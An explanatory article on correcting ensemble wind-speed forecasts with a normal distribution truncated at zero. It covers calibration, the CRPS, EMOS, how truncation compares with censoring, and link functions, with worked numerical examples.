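# Correcting ensemble forecasts of nonnegative quantities with a normal distribution truncated at zero

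## What is wrong with a raw ensemble forecast, and what should a correction achieve?

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts of the same quantity, such as tomorrow's noon wind speed at an airport, from several runs of a weather model with slightly different starting conditions or model settings. Forecasters treat wider scatter among the runs as a sign of greater uncertainty. But the scatter is usually too small, and its centre is often too high or too low, so forecasters correct the ensemble statistically, using past forecasts and the observations that followed them, in a step called post-processing. For quantities that cannot be negative, such as wind speed and wind power, one common correction replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution cut off at zero.

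### How an ensemble comes about

A numerical weather prediction model starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere and solves the physical equations forward in time. The estimate is always somewhat wrong because nobody can observe the whole atmosphere. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small initial errors grow as the forecast runs (Phipps, Lerch and colleagues, *Evaluating ensemble post-processing for wind power forecasts*, 2022). A single run gives no indication of how large these errors have become. Forecasters can get some indication by running the model many times from slightly different starting states and seeing how far the runs drift apart.

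The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run such an ensemble routinely since December 1992. *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2014) describes its 51 members. One control run starts from the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere. The other 50 start from perturbed versions of that estimate and use slightly different, randomly varied model formulations. To produce some of the perturbations, the centre makes several independent estimates of the current atmosphere and uses the differences between them, as ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* describes.

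The 50 perturbed members are numbered arbitrarily. Member 7 in today's forecast has no connection with member 7 in tomorrow's, so we cannot learn from past forecasts that member 7 tends to be too windy. Statisticians call such members exchangeable, and a correction should give them all the same weight. In other ensembles, members keep the same identity from day to day. The University of Washington's ensemble of 2000, for example, consisted of five runs of one regional model, each with starting conditions from a different forecasting system, one of which was the US Navy's. The systematic errors of such members persist from day to day, so a correction can estimate them for each member.

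### Bias and underdispersion

Bias is a systematic error in the centre of the ensemble, such as wind speed forecasts that are half a metre per second too high on average. Underdispersion is a spread that is too small for the errors that occur, so the observation falls outside the ensemble's range too often.

The K members of an ensemble divide the number line into K + 1 intervals. If the observation behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to fall in any of them. Because K − 1 of the intervals lie inside the ensemble's range, the range should contain the observation in (K − 1)/(K + 1) of cases, which is two thirds for five members and 96% for fifty.

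The range of a real ensemble contains far fewer observations than it should. In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues tested the five-member Washington ensemble on 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. The ensemble's range contained 53.9% of the pressure observations and 28.7% of the temperature observations, when it should have contained 66.7% of each.

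Those figures are old and come from a small ensemble, but recent forecasts have the same fault. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, examined ECMWF's wind-speed forecasts for 9,246 stations worldwide over 79 days in autumn 2025. The forecasts came from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the machine-learned ensemble it has run alongside since July 2025. Both ensembles were strongly underdispersive and slightly biased, and both scored worse than climatology, which here meant using the station's 50 most recent wind observations as the forecast. The period was short, but Baran, Szokol and Szabó had reported the same ranking in 2021 from more than 1,500 days at over 1,000 stations in Europe and Asia. The underdispersion was worst at short lead times and decreased at longer ones, as the members diverged.

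Some of this probably comes from a difference in scale. The physics-based model works on a grid of about 9 km and the machine-learned one on about 30 km, while the station measures the wind at one mast, perhaps on a ridge or behind a row of trees. Perturbing the starting state of the atmosphere does little to represent that difference.

Correcting each member's bias by regression on past observations improves the centre of the ensemble but can make its spread worse, so the spread needs a separate correction. In the Pacific Northwest test, the share of pressure observations inside the ensemble range fell from 53.9% to 40.7% after the bias correction, because regression pulls every member toward the average observation and therefore closer to the other members.

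### Calibration, sharpness and two histograms

A corrected forecast should be a predictive distribution, meaning a probability distribution for the one future value, that is both calibrated and sharp. It is calibrated if forecast probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. It is sharp if it is concentrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, state the goal as maximizing sharpness "subject to calibration", and most later work on post-processing adopts it. Calibration is easy to achieve without sharpness. A climatological distribution for Pacific Northwest pressure had almost perfect coverage, with 67.0% of observations inside its two-thirds interval, but the interval was 11.8 millibars wide on average, three times the range of the raw ensemble.

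The rank histogram is the usual check of an ensemble's calibration. It shows how often, over a set of past forecasts, the observation took each rank among the K ensemble members, from 1 (below every member) to K + 1 (above every member). A calibrated ensemble gives a flat histogram. Underdispersion, or too little spread, puts too many observations in the two end bins and gives a U shape, while too much spread gives a hump in the middle. Bias makes the histogram slope. If the forecasts are too high, for example, too many observations fall in the low ranks.

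For a continuous predictive distribution with distribution function F, the counterpart of the rank is the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), where y is the observation. A PIT of 0.28 means that the forecast probability of a value at or below the observation was 28%. Over many calibrated forecasts, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram can be read the same way as a rank histogram.

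Both histograms can mislead. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms and that conditional bias can produce a U shape. For example, an ensemble with the right spread will overfill both end bins if it predicts too much wind in one kind of weather and too little in another. The 2007 paper illustrates the first point with a simulated forecaster. The truth is a normal distribution with variance 1 around a centre that the forecaster knows. Each time, the forecaster chooses at random whether to shift the centre up by half a unit, shift it down by half a unit, or leave it alone and inflate the variance to 1.69. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel and the PIT histogram looks flat, so a flat histogram, though necessary for a good forecast, is far from sufficient.

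### The continuous ranked probability score

Because of that gap, comparisons of forecasts rest mainly on a number that responds to calibration and sharpness together. The standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a predictive distribution function F and an observation y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(t) − 1{t ≥ y}]² dt,

where 1{t ≥ y} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation. The score is the integrated squared gap between the forecast's curve and that step, so lower is better. An equivalent form is

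CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the observation. The second gives back half the average distance between two draws, so an honest admission of uncertainty is not charged in full. The score has the unit of the observation, and for a forecast of a single value it reduces to the absolute error.

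For an ensemble of three members, 1, 2 and 3 m/s, and an observation of 4 m/s, the distances to the observation are 3, 2 and 1, with mean 2. Among the nine ordered pairs of members, three pair a member with itself, four differ by 1 and two differ by 2, so the mean distance is 8/9 and half of it is 4/9. The CRPS is therefore 2 − 4/9 = 14/9, or about 1.56 m/s. Integrating the squared difference between the forecast curve and the observation's step gives the same result. The forecast curve is 1/3 between 1 and 2, 2/3 between 2 and 3, and 1 from 3 onward, while the step is 0 until 4, so the integral is 1/9 + 4/9 + 1 = 14/9.

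Widening the ensemble to 0, 2 and 4 m/s without moving its centre improves the score to 1.11 when the observation is 4 m/s. If the observation were 2 m/s, the narrow ensemble would score better, with 0.22 against 0.44 for the wide one. Which spread is better depends on how often the observation lands far from the centre, so comparing them requires an average over many forecasts.

For this averaging to be fair the score must be proper. A score is proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution G gets the best expected score by issuing G, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The CRPS passes, and the reason is short. At any threshold t, the outcome falls at or below t with probability G(t), so the expected squared gap there is

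[F(t) − G(t)]² + G(t)[1 − G(t)].

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero when F = G. This remains true after integrating over t, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

Plausible scores can fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss a rule whose reward is the predictive density at the observed value. A forecaster who believes the outcome follows a standard normal distribution expects to score 0.28 on average by issuing that distribution, but 0.38 by issuing a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, which the forecaster knows is far too narrow. The rule therefore rewards overconfidence, the fault that post-processing is meant to remove.

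A CRPS of 1.2 m/s means little on its own, since some places and seasons are harder to forecast than others. Authors therefore often report a skill score, the percentage by which a forecast's mean score improves on that of a reference forecast:

skill = 100 × (1 − mean CRPS of the forecast / mean CRPS of the reference).

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 100, the reference forecast has a score of 0, and a forecast worse than the reference has a negative score. The score therefore depends on the choice of reference, and a weak reference makes a forecast look better. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is proper, so the mean score is the safer basis for ranking methods.

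### Ensemble model output statistics in its Gaussian form

The method that Gneiting and colleagues tested in the Pacific Northwest is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), also called nonhomogeneous regression. It replaces the members X₁, …, X_m with one normal distribution,

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + b_mX_m, c + dS²),

where S² is the variance of the ensemble and c and d are not negative. The mean is an ordinary regression on the members, which removes bias and weights the better members more heavily. With exchangeable members the weights must be equal, and the mean becomes a + b times the ensemble mean.

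EMOS lets the forecast variance change with the spread of the ensemble, whereas ordinary regression would give every forecast the same error variance. The spread does contain some information about the error. For pressure, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was 0.33. The coefficient d sets how strongly the forecast variance depends on the ensemble variance, and c adds the uncertainty that the ensemble misses. If spread and error are unrelated in the training data, the fitted d will be close to zero and the forecast variance will be nearly constant.

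The coefficients came from the 40 most recent forecast days, and the test covered 39 days between April and June 2000. The CRPS of the raw and bias-corrected ensembles was computed after smoothing the members with a normal curve.

| Forecast | Share of observations in the two-thirds interval | Mean width of interval | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (millibars): raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 |
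| Pressure: each member bias-corrected | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| Pressure: EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 |
| Temperature (kelvin): raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Temperature: each member bias-corrected | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 |
| Temperature: EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 |

EMOS has a skill of 14% for pressure and 22% for temperature relative to the raw ensemble. Its temperature intervals are more than twice as wide, as one would expect, since the raw intervals covered 28.7% of observations.

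EMOS can also narrow the forecast interval. In 28% of the pressure forecasts, its interval was shorter than the range of the raw ensemble. At Hope Airport in British Columbia on one day in May 2000, the five members ran from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, while the EMOS interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9. Spread had been only weakly related to error in the preceding weeks, so the fitted d was practically zero and the unusually large spread that day had almost no effect on the interval. The observation fell inside the shorter interval, with a PIT of 0.28.

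### Light wind

Gaussian EMOS suits pressure and temperature because their forecast errors are roughly normal, but wind speed cannot be negative. If the forecast for a calm morning has a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, zero lies one standard deviation below the mean. The forecast then assigns a 16% probability to negative wind speeds, and its 10th percentile is −0.6 m/s. With a mean of 12 m/s and the same standard deviation, the probability below zero is only about one in a billion, so the problem is limited to light winds.

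The probability that the calm-morning forecast gives to negative wind speeds adds only about 0.014 m/s to its CRPS, whatever the observation. It does more harm to anyone who needs the lower percentiles or the probability that the wind stays below some low threshold. For forecasts at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery used a normal distribution but moved the probability below zero onto zero. On the calm morning, this would mean forecasting a 16% chance of no wind at all. The alternative is to discard the negative part and rescale the rest, which gives a truncated normal distribution with no lump of probability at zero.

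## What is a normal distribution truncated at zero, and how does it differ from a censored one?

A normal distribution truncated at zero is a normal distribution with everything below zero removed and the rest scaled up so that its total probability is one. Suppose we draw 1,000 wind speeds from a normal distribution with mean 2 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s, as on the calm morning in the previous section. About 159 of them will be negative. If we discard those, the remaining 841 or so are a sample from the truncated distribution. If we set them to zero instead, all 1,000 values are a sample from the censored distribution.

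### Density, distribution function and quantiles

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the original normal distribution. After truncation they no longer have those meanings, so statisticians call μ the location and σ the scale. Let φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) be the standard normal density and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The original distribution has probability Φ(μ/σ) above zero, and dividing its density by that amount gives the truncated density,

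g(x) = φ((x − μ)/σ) / (σΦ(μ/σ)) for x ≥ 0,

with g(x) = 0 for negative x. On the calm morning μ/σ = 1 and Φ(1) = 0.841, so truncation removes 15.9% of the probability and raises the density by 19% at every speed above zero. The shape above zero stays the same. The peak is still at 2 m/s, and a wind of 4 m/s is still as likely relative to a wind of 1 m/s as it was before.

For the distribution function we subtract the probability below zero and then rescale:

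F(x) = [Φ((x − μ)/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ)] / Φ(μ/σ) for x ≥ 0.

This is 0 at x = 0 and approaches 1 for large x, as it should. The version in Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013), *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, lacks the subtraction, presumably by mistake. For the calm morning, that version starts at 0.19 and approaches 1.19.

The quantile function is easiest to find from the top. If the truncated distribution has probability 1 − p above x, the original normal distribution has probability (1 − p)Φ(μ/σ) above the same x. Solving for x gives

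F⁻¹(p) = μ − σΦ⁻¹((1 − p)Φ(μ/σ)).

For the median of the example, (1 − p)Φ(μ/σ) is half of 0.841, or 0.421. The standard normal quantile at 0.421 is −0.20, so the median is 2 + 2 × 0.20 = 2.40 m/s. The same formula gives a central 90% interval from 0.32 to 5.45 m/s. The 10th percentile is 0.61 m/s, compared with −0.6 m/s under the ordinary normal forecast.

### Mean and variance

To derive the mean, multiply the density by x and integrate from zero upward. With the substitution z = (x − μ)/σ, the variable x becomes μ + σz and the lower limit becomes −μ/σ, so that

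Φ(μ/σ) × mean = μ ∫ φ(z) dz + σ ∫ zφ(z) dz,

where both integrals run from −μ/σ to infinity. The first integral is Φ(μ/σ). For the second, note that the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral equals φ(−μ/σ), which is φ(μ/σ) by symmetry. Dividing by Φ(μ/σ) gives

mean = μ + σλ, where λ = φ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ).

Statisticians know λ as the inverse Mills ratio. A similar calculation with z², using integration by parts, gives

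variance = σ²(1 − λμ/σ − λ²).

On the calm morning, λ = 0.242/0.841 = 0.288. The mean is 2 + 2 × 0.288 = 2.58 m/s, and the standard deviation is 2 × √(1 − 0.288 − 0.083) = 1.59 m/s.

Truncation has raised the mean by 0.58 m/s, so a forecaster who simply truncates an unbiased normal forecast introduces a bias in light winds. The forecaster can avoid this by fitting the rule for μ and σ with the truncation already in place. Baran (2013), in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting using Bayesian model averaging with truncated normal components*, gives the same formulas for the mean and variance and tries several ways of fitting. One treats the location as if it were the mean and estimates it by regressing observed wind speeds on forecasts. Baran calls this approach naive but notes that the error shrinks quickly as μ grows.

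Baran writes the truncated distribution as N⁰(μ, σ²), and other authors write N₀(μ, σ²) or put the interval [0, ∞) in the subscript. These notations make it easy to mistake μ and σ² for the mean and variance of the truncated distribution, but N⁰(2, 4) has mean 2.58 and variance 2.52.

The standard deviation of a normal distribution truncated at zero is always smaller than its mean, so no choice of μ and σ reproduces both the original mean and the original standard deviation of the calm-morning forecast, which were each 2 m/s.

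### From nearly Gaussian to half-normal

The shape of the distribution depends only on the ratio μ/σ, because multiplying both parameters by the same number has the same effect as changing the units. The table therefore keeps the scale σ at 2 m/s and varies the location μ.

| Location μ (m/s) | μ/σ | Probability removed | Mean (m/s) | Median (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
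| 6 | 3 | 0.1% | 6.01 | 6.00 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 4.11 | 4.06 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.58 | 2.40 | 1.59 |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| −2 | −1 | 84.1% | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

When the ratio μ/σ is 3, the forecast is almost a normal distribution, because the truncation's correction to the mean contains the factor φ(μ/σ), which shrinks like exp(−μ²/2σ²). As the ratio falls, the distribution becomes skewed to the right, with its mean above its median and its median above its peak. It also becomes narrower, even if σ stays the same. One fitted rule can therefore produce nearly symmetric forecasts on windy days and skewed ones on calm days, without a separate parameter for skewness.

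When μ = 0, truncation removes half of the normal distribution. The result is the half-normal distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls from there. Its mean is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ.

The −2 m/s in the last row is the centre of the normal distribution before truncation, not a forecast wind speed. Truncation keeps only the upper tail, which gives a valid distribution of positive speeds with a mean of 1.05 m/s. Any real μ and any positive σ give a valid density. As μ falls further below zero with σ fixed, the density becomes closer to an exponential one. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) uses a logistic distribution truncated at zero and likewise notes that its location may be negative and is not the mean.

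Requiring the location μ to be nonnegative would restrict the forecasts for very light wind, because the mean could not fall below 0.80σ and the density could not be more skewed than the half-normal. Baran and Baran (2021), in *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation*, use both approaches. Their linear rule allows an intercept of either sign, so the location can be negative when the ensemble predicts near calm. Their neural network computes the location as an exponential, so it is always positive. This restriction may have done little harm, because they forecast wind at 100 m above the ground, where near-calm conditions are probably less common than at the usual 10 m.

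### Censoring at zero

A censored normal distribution keeps all the probability of the original and moves the part below zero onto zero itself. Its distribution function is Φ((x − μ)/σ) for x ≥ 0 and 0 for negative x. It therefore jumps from 0 to Φ(−μ/σ) at zero and follows the ordinary normal curve afterwards. Lakatos (2025), in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing*, gives its mean as

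μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

which is the truncated mean multiplied by Φ(μ/σ). That makes sense, because a censored variable is zero with probability Φ(−μ/σ) and otherwise follows the truncated distribution. With μ = σ = 2 the mean is 0.841 × 2.58 = 2.17 m/s.

| Calm morning, μ = 2 m/s and σ = 2 m/s | Normal | Truncated | Censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly zero | 0 | 0 | 15.9% |
| Probability of 1 m/s or less | 30.9% | 17.8% | 30.9% |
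| Probability of more than 5 m/s | 6.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Median (m/s) | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Mean (m/s) | 2.00 | 2.58 | 2.17 |
| Standard deviation (m/s) | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Central 90% interval (m/s) | −1.29 to 5.29 | 0.32 to 5.45 | 0 to 5.29 |

Censoring leaves the probabilities of values above zero unchanged, while truncation changes all of them, so the two forecasts score differently. If the observation is exactly zero, the CRPS is 1.68 m/s for the truncated forecast and 1.19 m/s for the censored one. If the observation is 4 m/s, the CRPS is 0.93 m/s for the truncated forecast and again 1.19 m/s for the censored one. These figures use the same μ and σ for both distributions. In practice, forecasters fit each distribution separately and generally get different values of μ and σ.

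Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules*, treat the two distributions as cases of one family. The paper describes an R package that computes the CRPS for many distributions. In the version with a single bound at zero, we choose a probability L for the value zero and spread the remaining 1 − L over the truncated normal distribution:

F(x) = L + (1 − L) × F_truncated(x) for x ≥ 0.

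Setting L = 0 gives the truncated normal, and L = Φ(−μ/σ) gives the censored one. We can also model L separately. Economists call this a two-part model, with one regression for whether the outcome exceeds zero and another for how large it is if it does.

### Which observations call for which

The choice between the two distributions depends on how often the observation is exactly zero. A continuous distribution gives probability zero to any single value, so it cannot account for a value that recurs. Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, makes this argument about the data on household spending on durable goods that led the economist James Tobin to the subject in 1958, in which several households had spent nothing. In a forecast archive, the same problem appears in the PIT histogram, because a truncated forecast has F(0) = 0 and every zero observation falls at the extreme left of the first bin.

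Rain is the clearest case for putting probability at zero, because the amount on a dry day is exactly zero. Messner, Mayr and Zeileis (2015), in *Heteroscedastic Censored and Truncated Regression with crch*, fitted both a censored and a two-part model to three-day rainfall at Innsbruck, using forecasts made five to eight days ahead. They used the square root of the rainfall and a logistic distribution in place of the normal. In the censored model, whatever makes rain more likely also makes it heavier, in a fixed relation. The two-part model removes that restriction by adding three coefficients, and it fitted better even after a penalty for them (an Akaike information criterion of 17,745 against 17,850, where lower is better). For an ensemble with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9 on the square-root scale, the chance of more than 5 mm was 21% under the two-part model and 18% under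 the censored one. Censoring is therefore a reasonable first choice for rain, though its single pair of parameters can be too rigid.

Solar output is an even more extreme case, because it is exactly zero at night. A truncated normal puts all its probability above zero whatever its parameters, so it can only approximate these zeros by concentrating its probability in a narrow band just above zero. A censored normal puts 97.7% of its probability at zero when μ = −2σ and 99.9% when μ = −3σ. Lakatos used a censored normal for hourly solar irradiance at 18 stations in northern Chile. The formula for μ in that model includes the share of ensemble members that predict zero, so a large share can make μ very negative. Wind power can also be exactly zero, because a turbine produces nothing in very light wind. It has a maximum too, so some models censor it at both ends.

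Calm wind is harder to classify, because many of the zeros in wind records come from the instrument. According to the National Weather Service's *Ultrasonic Ice Free Wind Sensor*, the wind sensor at automated stations in the United States starts to respond at 2 knots, and the stations report anything at or below that speed as calm. The air was probably moving too slowly to register. Strictly, this is censoring at 2 knots (1.03 m/s) rather than at zero. A truncated normal forecast can still give the probability of a calm report, which is F(1.03), or 18% on the calm morning.

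How much this matters depends on the wind variable. In *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging*, Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery (2010) used data from Pacific Northwest airport stations, which recorded speeds below one knot as zero. They saw no need for a separate probability of zero in that region, unlike in their earlier work on rain. But their variable was the highest hourly reading over 18 hours, which is rarely zero. Hourly readings at a sheltered valley station could contain many more zeros. Sloughter and colleagues fitted gamma distributions using the logarithm of each observed speed, which is undefined at zero. For recorded zeros, they instead used the probability of a speed between zero and one knot. The truncated normal density is finite and positive at zero, so it can still be fitted when there are a few recorded zeros. If there are many,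 using the probability of a speed below the instrument's threshold for each zero is more faithful to what the station measured.

### Why the 2010 title speaks of censoring

*Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed* (Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2010) introduced the truncated normal version of EMOS. Its subtitle is "ensemble model output statistics by using heteroscedastic censored regression", and the abstract adds "tobit" in brackets. "Heteroscedastic" means that the variance differs from one forecast to the next. "Censored regression" and "tobit" would lead a reader to expect a forecast with a positive probability of exactly zero.

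The method has no such lump of probability at zero. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013), one of whom co-wrote the original paper, describe its predictive distribution as a single normal distribution truncated at zero. Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013), in *Extending Extended Logistic Regression for Ensemble Post-Processing*, noticed the mismatch and renamed the method "heteroscedastic truncated Gaussian regression" for their comparison.

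The title may follow an older usage in economics. Amemiya's survey uses "tobit" for regression models in which the outcome has a restricted range, and notes that they are also called censored or truncated regression models. It reserves "Standard Tobit" for the censored model and calls the other the "truncated Standard Tobit model". Amemiya distinguishes them by their data. In censored data, the analyst knows that a household spent nothing and knows its income, whereas truncated data leave out such households altogether. Neither description quite fits wind speed, since there were no negative speeds to record as zero or leave out of the archive. The part of the normal distribution below zero is used only to construct the density above zero.

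The `crch` function that Messner, Mayr and Zeileis wrote for R fits a censored model unless the user sets `truncated = TRUE`. Someone who relied on the word "censored" in the title of the 2010 paper, set the lower limit to zero and left the other settings alone would therefore fit a censored model instead of the truncated one in the paper.

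## Why is this distribution chosen, and how does the ensemble set its parameters?

Forecasters adopted the truncated normal for wind speed largely because it let them keep the Gaussian EMOS model almost unchanged. The ensemble still sets two parameters through linear formulas, and truncation removes the negative speeds. The model also assumes that forecast errors are roughly symmetric once the wind is well above zero, which is least likely to hold in strong wind.

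### The 2010 model and its test

Forecasters had already tried other ways of handling the lower limit of zero. Brown, Katz and Murphy (1984) fitted normal distributions to the square root of wind speed, but a square root cannot be negative either, so the difficulty near zero remains. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting at the Stateline Wind Energy Center*, Gneiting, Larson and colleagues (2004) used a censored normal, which they called a "cut-off normal", for forecasts two hours ahead. The median of a censored normal is zero whenever its location is zero or negative, whereas a truncated normal always has a positive median.

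Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting put a truncated normal into the EMOS model. In the notation of Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting on a Grid Based on Ensemble Model Output*, the forecast is

N₀(μ, σ²), with μ = a + b₁f₁ + … + b_mf_m and σ² = c + dS²,

where f₁, …, f_m are the ensemble members and S² is their variance. The right-hand sides are the same as in Gaussian EMOS. But they now give the location and the squared scale instead of the mean and variance of the forecast. Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting chose the coefficients that minimized the mean CRPS over past forecasts.

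They tested the method on 48-hour forecasts of maximum wind speed in the Pacific Northwest, using the University of Washington ensemble. By 2008 this ensemble had eight members on a 12 km grid. Baran and Lerch (2014), in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, examined that year's forecasts at 101 stations. Each observation was the highest hourly reading over 12 hours, though Sloughter and colleagues give the period as 18 hours. The ensemble's range contained only 45.2% of the observations, whereas the range of eight well-spread members should have contained 77.8%.

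Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting report that their corrected forecasts were calibrated and sharp, and substantially better than the raw ensemble and climatology. They fitted the model once with a single set of coefficients for the whole region and once with separate coefficients for each station. The separate fits scored better because they could adapt to local conditions. But the raw ensemble and climatology are weak references, and another nonnegative distribution might have beaten them too, so the results are good evidence for post-processing but much weaker evidence for the truncated normal in particular.

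### Which reasons for the choice hold up?

Some of the usual reasons are claims about wind speed, which data can contradict. Others only make the model easier to fit.

Truncation guarantees that no forecast includes negative speeds. The gamma, log-normal and censored normal distributions guarantee this too, so the requirement does not single out the truncated normal. It does rule out the ordinary normal, and it counts against the generalized extreme value distribution, a three-parameter family designed for maxima, which can give negative speeds a positive probability.

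Scheuerer and Möller prefer truncation to censoring because they regard wind speeds as sometimes very small but never exactly zero. This is reasonable for actual wind speeds, but some datasets contain recorded zeros. In the Pacific Northwest data of *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* (2012), for example, the stations recorded speeds below two knots as zero.

Long records of wind speed are skewed to the right, but that alone does not show that a predictive distribution should be skewed. Baran and Lerch write that a nonnegative variable such as wind speed requires a skewed distribution, but a predictive distribution only has to describe what remains uncertain on one day, after the ensemble has indicated whether that day will be calm or stormy. A long record mixes both kinds of day. If there are many calm days and few stormy ones, the record will be skewed even when the errors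 on each day are symmetric.

The truncated normal is skewed when μ is small relative to σ and almost symmetric when μ is large. Its skewness, which would be zero for a symmetric distribution, is 0.59 when μ/σ = 1, 0.22 when μ/σ = 2 and 0.04 when μ/σ = 3. The skewness of gamma and log-normal distributions falls much more slowly. On a fairly windy day, with a forecast mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the three distributions compare as follows.

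| Distribution | Skewness | Probability of more than 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 0.04 | 0.14% |
| Gamma | 0.67 | 0.71% |
| Log-normal | 1.04 | 1.1% |

The log-normal forecast has the same mean and standard deviation as the truncated normal, but it makes a wind above 12 m/s nearly eight times as likely. Choosing the truncated normal therefore means assuming that strong winds are rarer.

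Recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that claim. In *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (preprint 2025, journal 2026), Baran and Lakatos fitted the truncated normal model to ECMWF forecasts at 8,726 weather stations. They scored the forecast probabilities that the wind would exceed 5, 10 and 15 m/s. The model's advantage over the raw ensemble was large at 5 m/s and shrank as the threshold rose. They suggest that distributions with heavier upper tails may suit strong winds better. Scarce training data could also contribute, because a station may have few strong winds in the 60 days used for each fit. A heavier tail also need not mean more skewness, since the truncated logistic distribution, which Scheuerer and Möller also tried, has heavier tails than the truncated normal but is just as close to symmetric far from zero.

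If errors in moderate wind are close to normal, the truncated normal has the further advantage that it approaches Gaussian EMOS as the wind increases, without a threshold at which the forecaster has to change models. Baran and Lerch tested a combined model that issues a truncated normal when the ensemble median is below a chosen speed and a log-normal otherwise. The log-normal gives strong winds a heavier tail, but the forecast distribution changes abruptly at the threshold, and the forecaster has to choose the threshold as well as fit both models.

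The truncated normal distribution has only two parameters, which helps when training data are limited, because each extra coefficient makes the estimates of the others less certain. This is an advantage over the generalized extreme value distribution, which has three parameters, but not over the gamma or log-normal, which also have two. With a single weight for the ensemble mean, the truncated normal model has four coefficients to estimate.

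The truncated normal has a closed formula for the CRPS, which saves a great deal of computing time. Each fit evaluates the score many times, and without the formula each evaluation would need a numerical integral. Baran and Lakatos fitted a separate model for each station, each of 15 lead times and each of 262 forecast days, which comes to as many as 34 million fits for one ensemble configuration. This advantage is less distinctive now, because Scheuerer and Möller derived closed formulas for the gamma and the truncated logistic in 2015, and the log-normal has one too.

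The truncated normal is also convenient because its location can be negative. For example, with an intercept of −0.5, a weight of 1 and an ensemble mean of 0.3 m/s, the linear formula gives a location of −0.2 m/s. A gamma distribution cannot have a negative mean, so a gamma model with the same formula for its mean needs restricted coefficients or separate treatment of such cases.

### The two link functions

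With exchangeable members, the location depends only on the ensemble mean f̄. A common way to write the model is then

μ = a + b²f̄ and σ² = c² + d²S².

These are the link functions, the formulas that turn ensemble statistics into parameters of the forecast. The intercept a shifts every location by the same number of metres per second. The coefficient b² is the change in the location when the ensemble mean rises by 1 m/s. At a sheltered station, where the real wind varies less than the modelled wind, b² should be below 1. Scheuerer and Möller found that the ensemble systematically forecast too little wind at Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, because the model's terrain lacked detail. The fit there has to raise the location through a, b² or both.

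The terms c² and d² play the same role as c and d in Gaussian EMOS, but they set the forecast's scale rather than its standard deviation. Even if d² = 0, so that the ensemble spread has no effect, the forecast's standard deviation still varies, because truncation narrows the distribution in light wind.

Squaring keeps the coefficients b², c² and d² from being negative, so a fitting program can try any real numbers for b, c and d. The variance c² + d²S² can't be negative, and a negative coefficient in place of b² would mean forecasting less wind when the ensemble predicts more. The intercept isn't squared because it may need to be negative. However, the derivative of b² is zero at b = 0, so a search that starts there can get stuck. Starting from a value such as b = 1 is safer.

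Negative weights are common when each member has its own weight. In the pressure forecast for Hope Airport, Gneiting and colleagues obtained a weight of −0.16 for one of the five members. That member and two others took their starting conditions from the same US forecasting centre, and the three members' forecasts had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with one another. When members are so alike, the fit can raise one weight and lower another with little effect on the score, so the individual weights mean little. Gneiting and colleagues set the negative weight to zero and refitted the model, repeating this until no negative weights were left. Three members remained, with weights of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.25. Across their whole test, the restricted forecasts were as good as the unrestricted ones. Fitting each weight as a squared coefficient also prevents negative weights, and requires only one fit.

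### The calm morning, from ensemble to forecast

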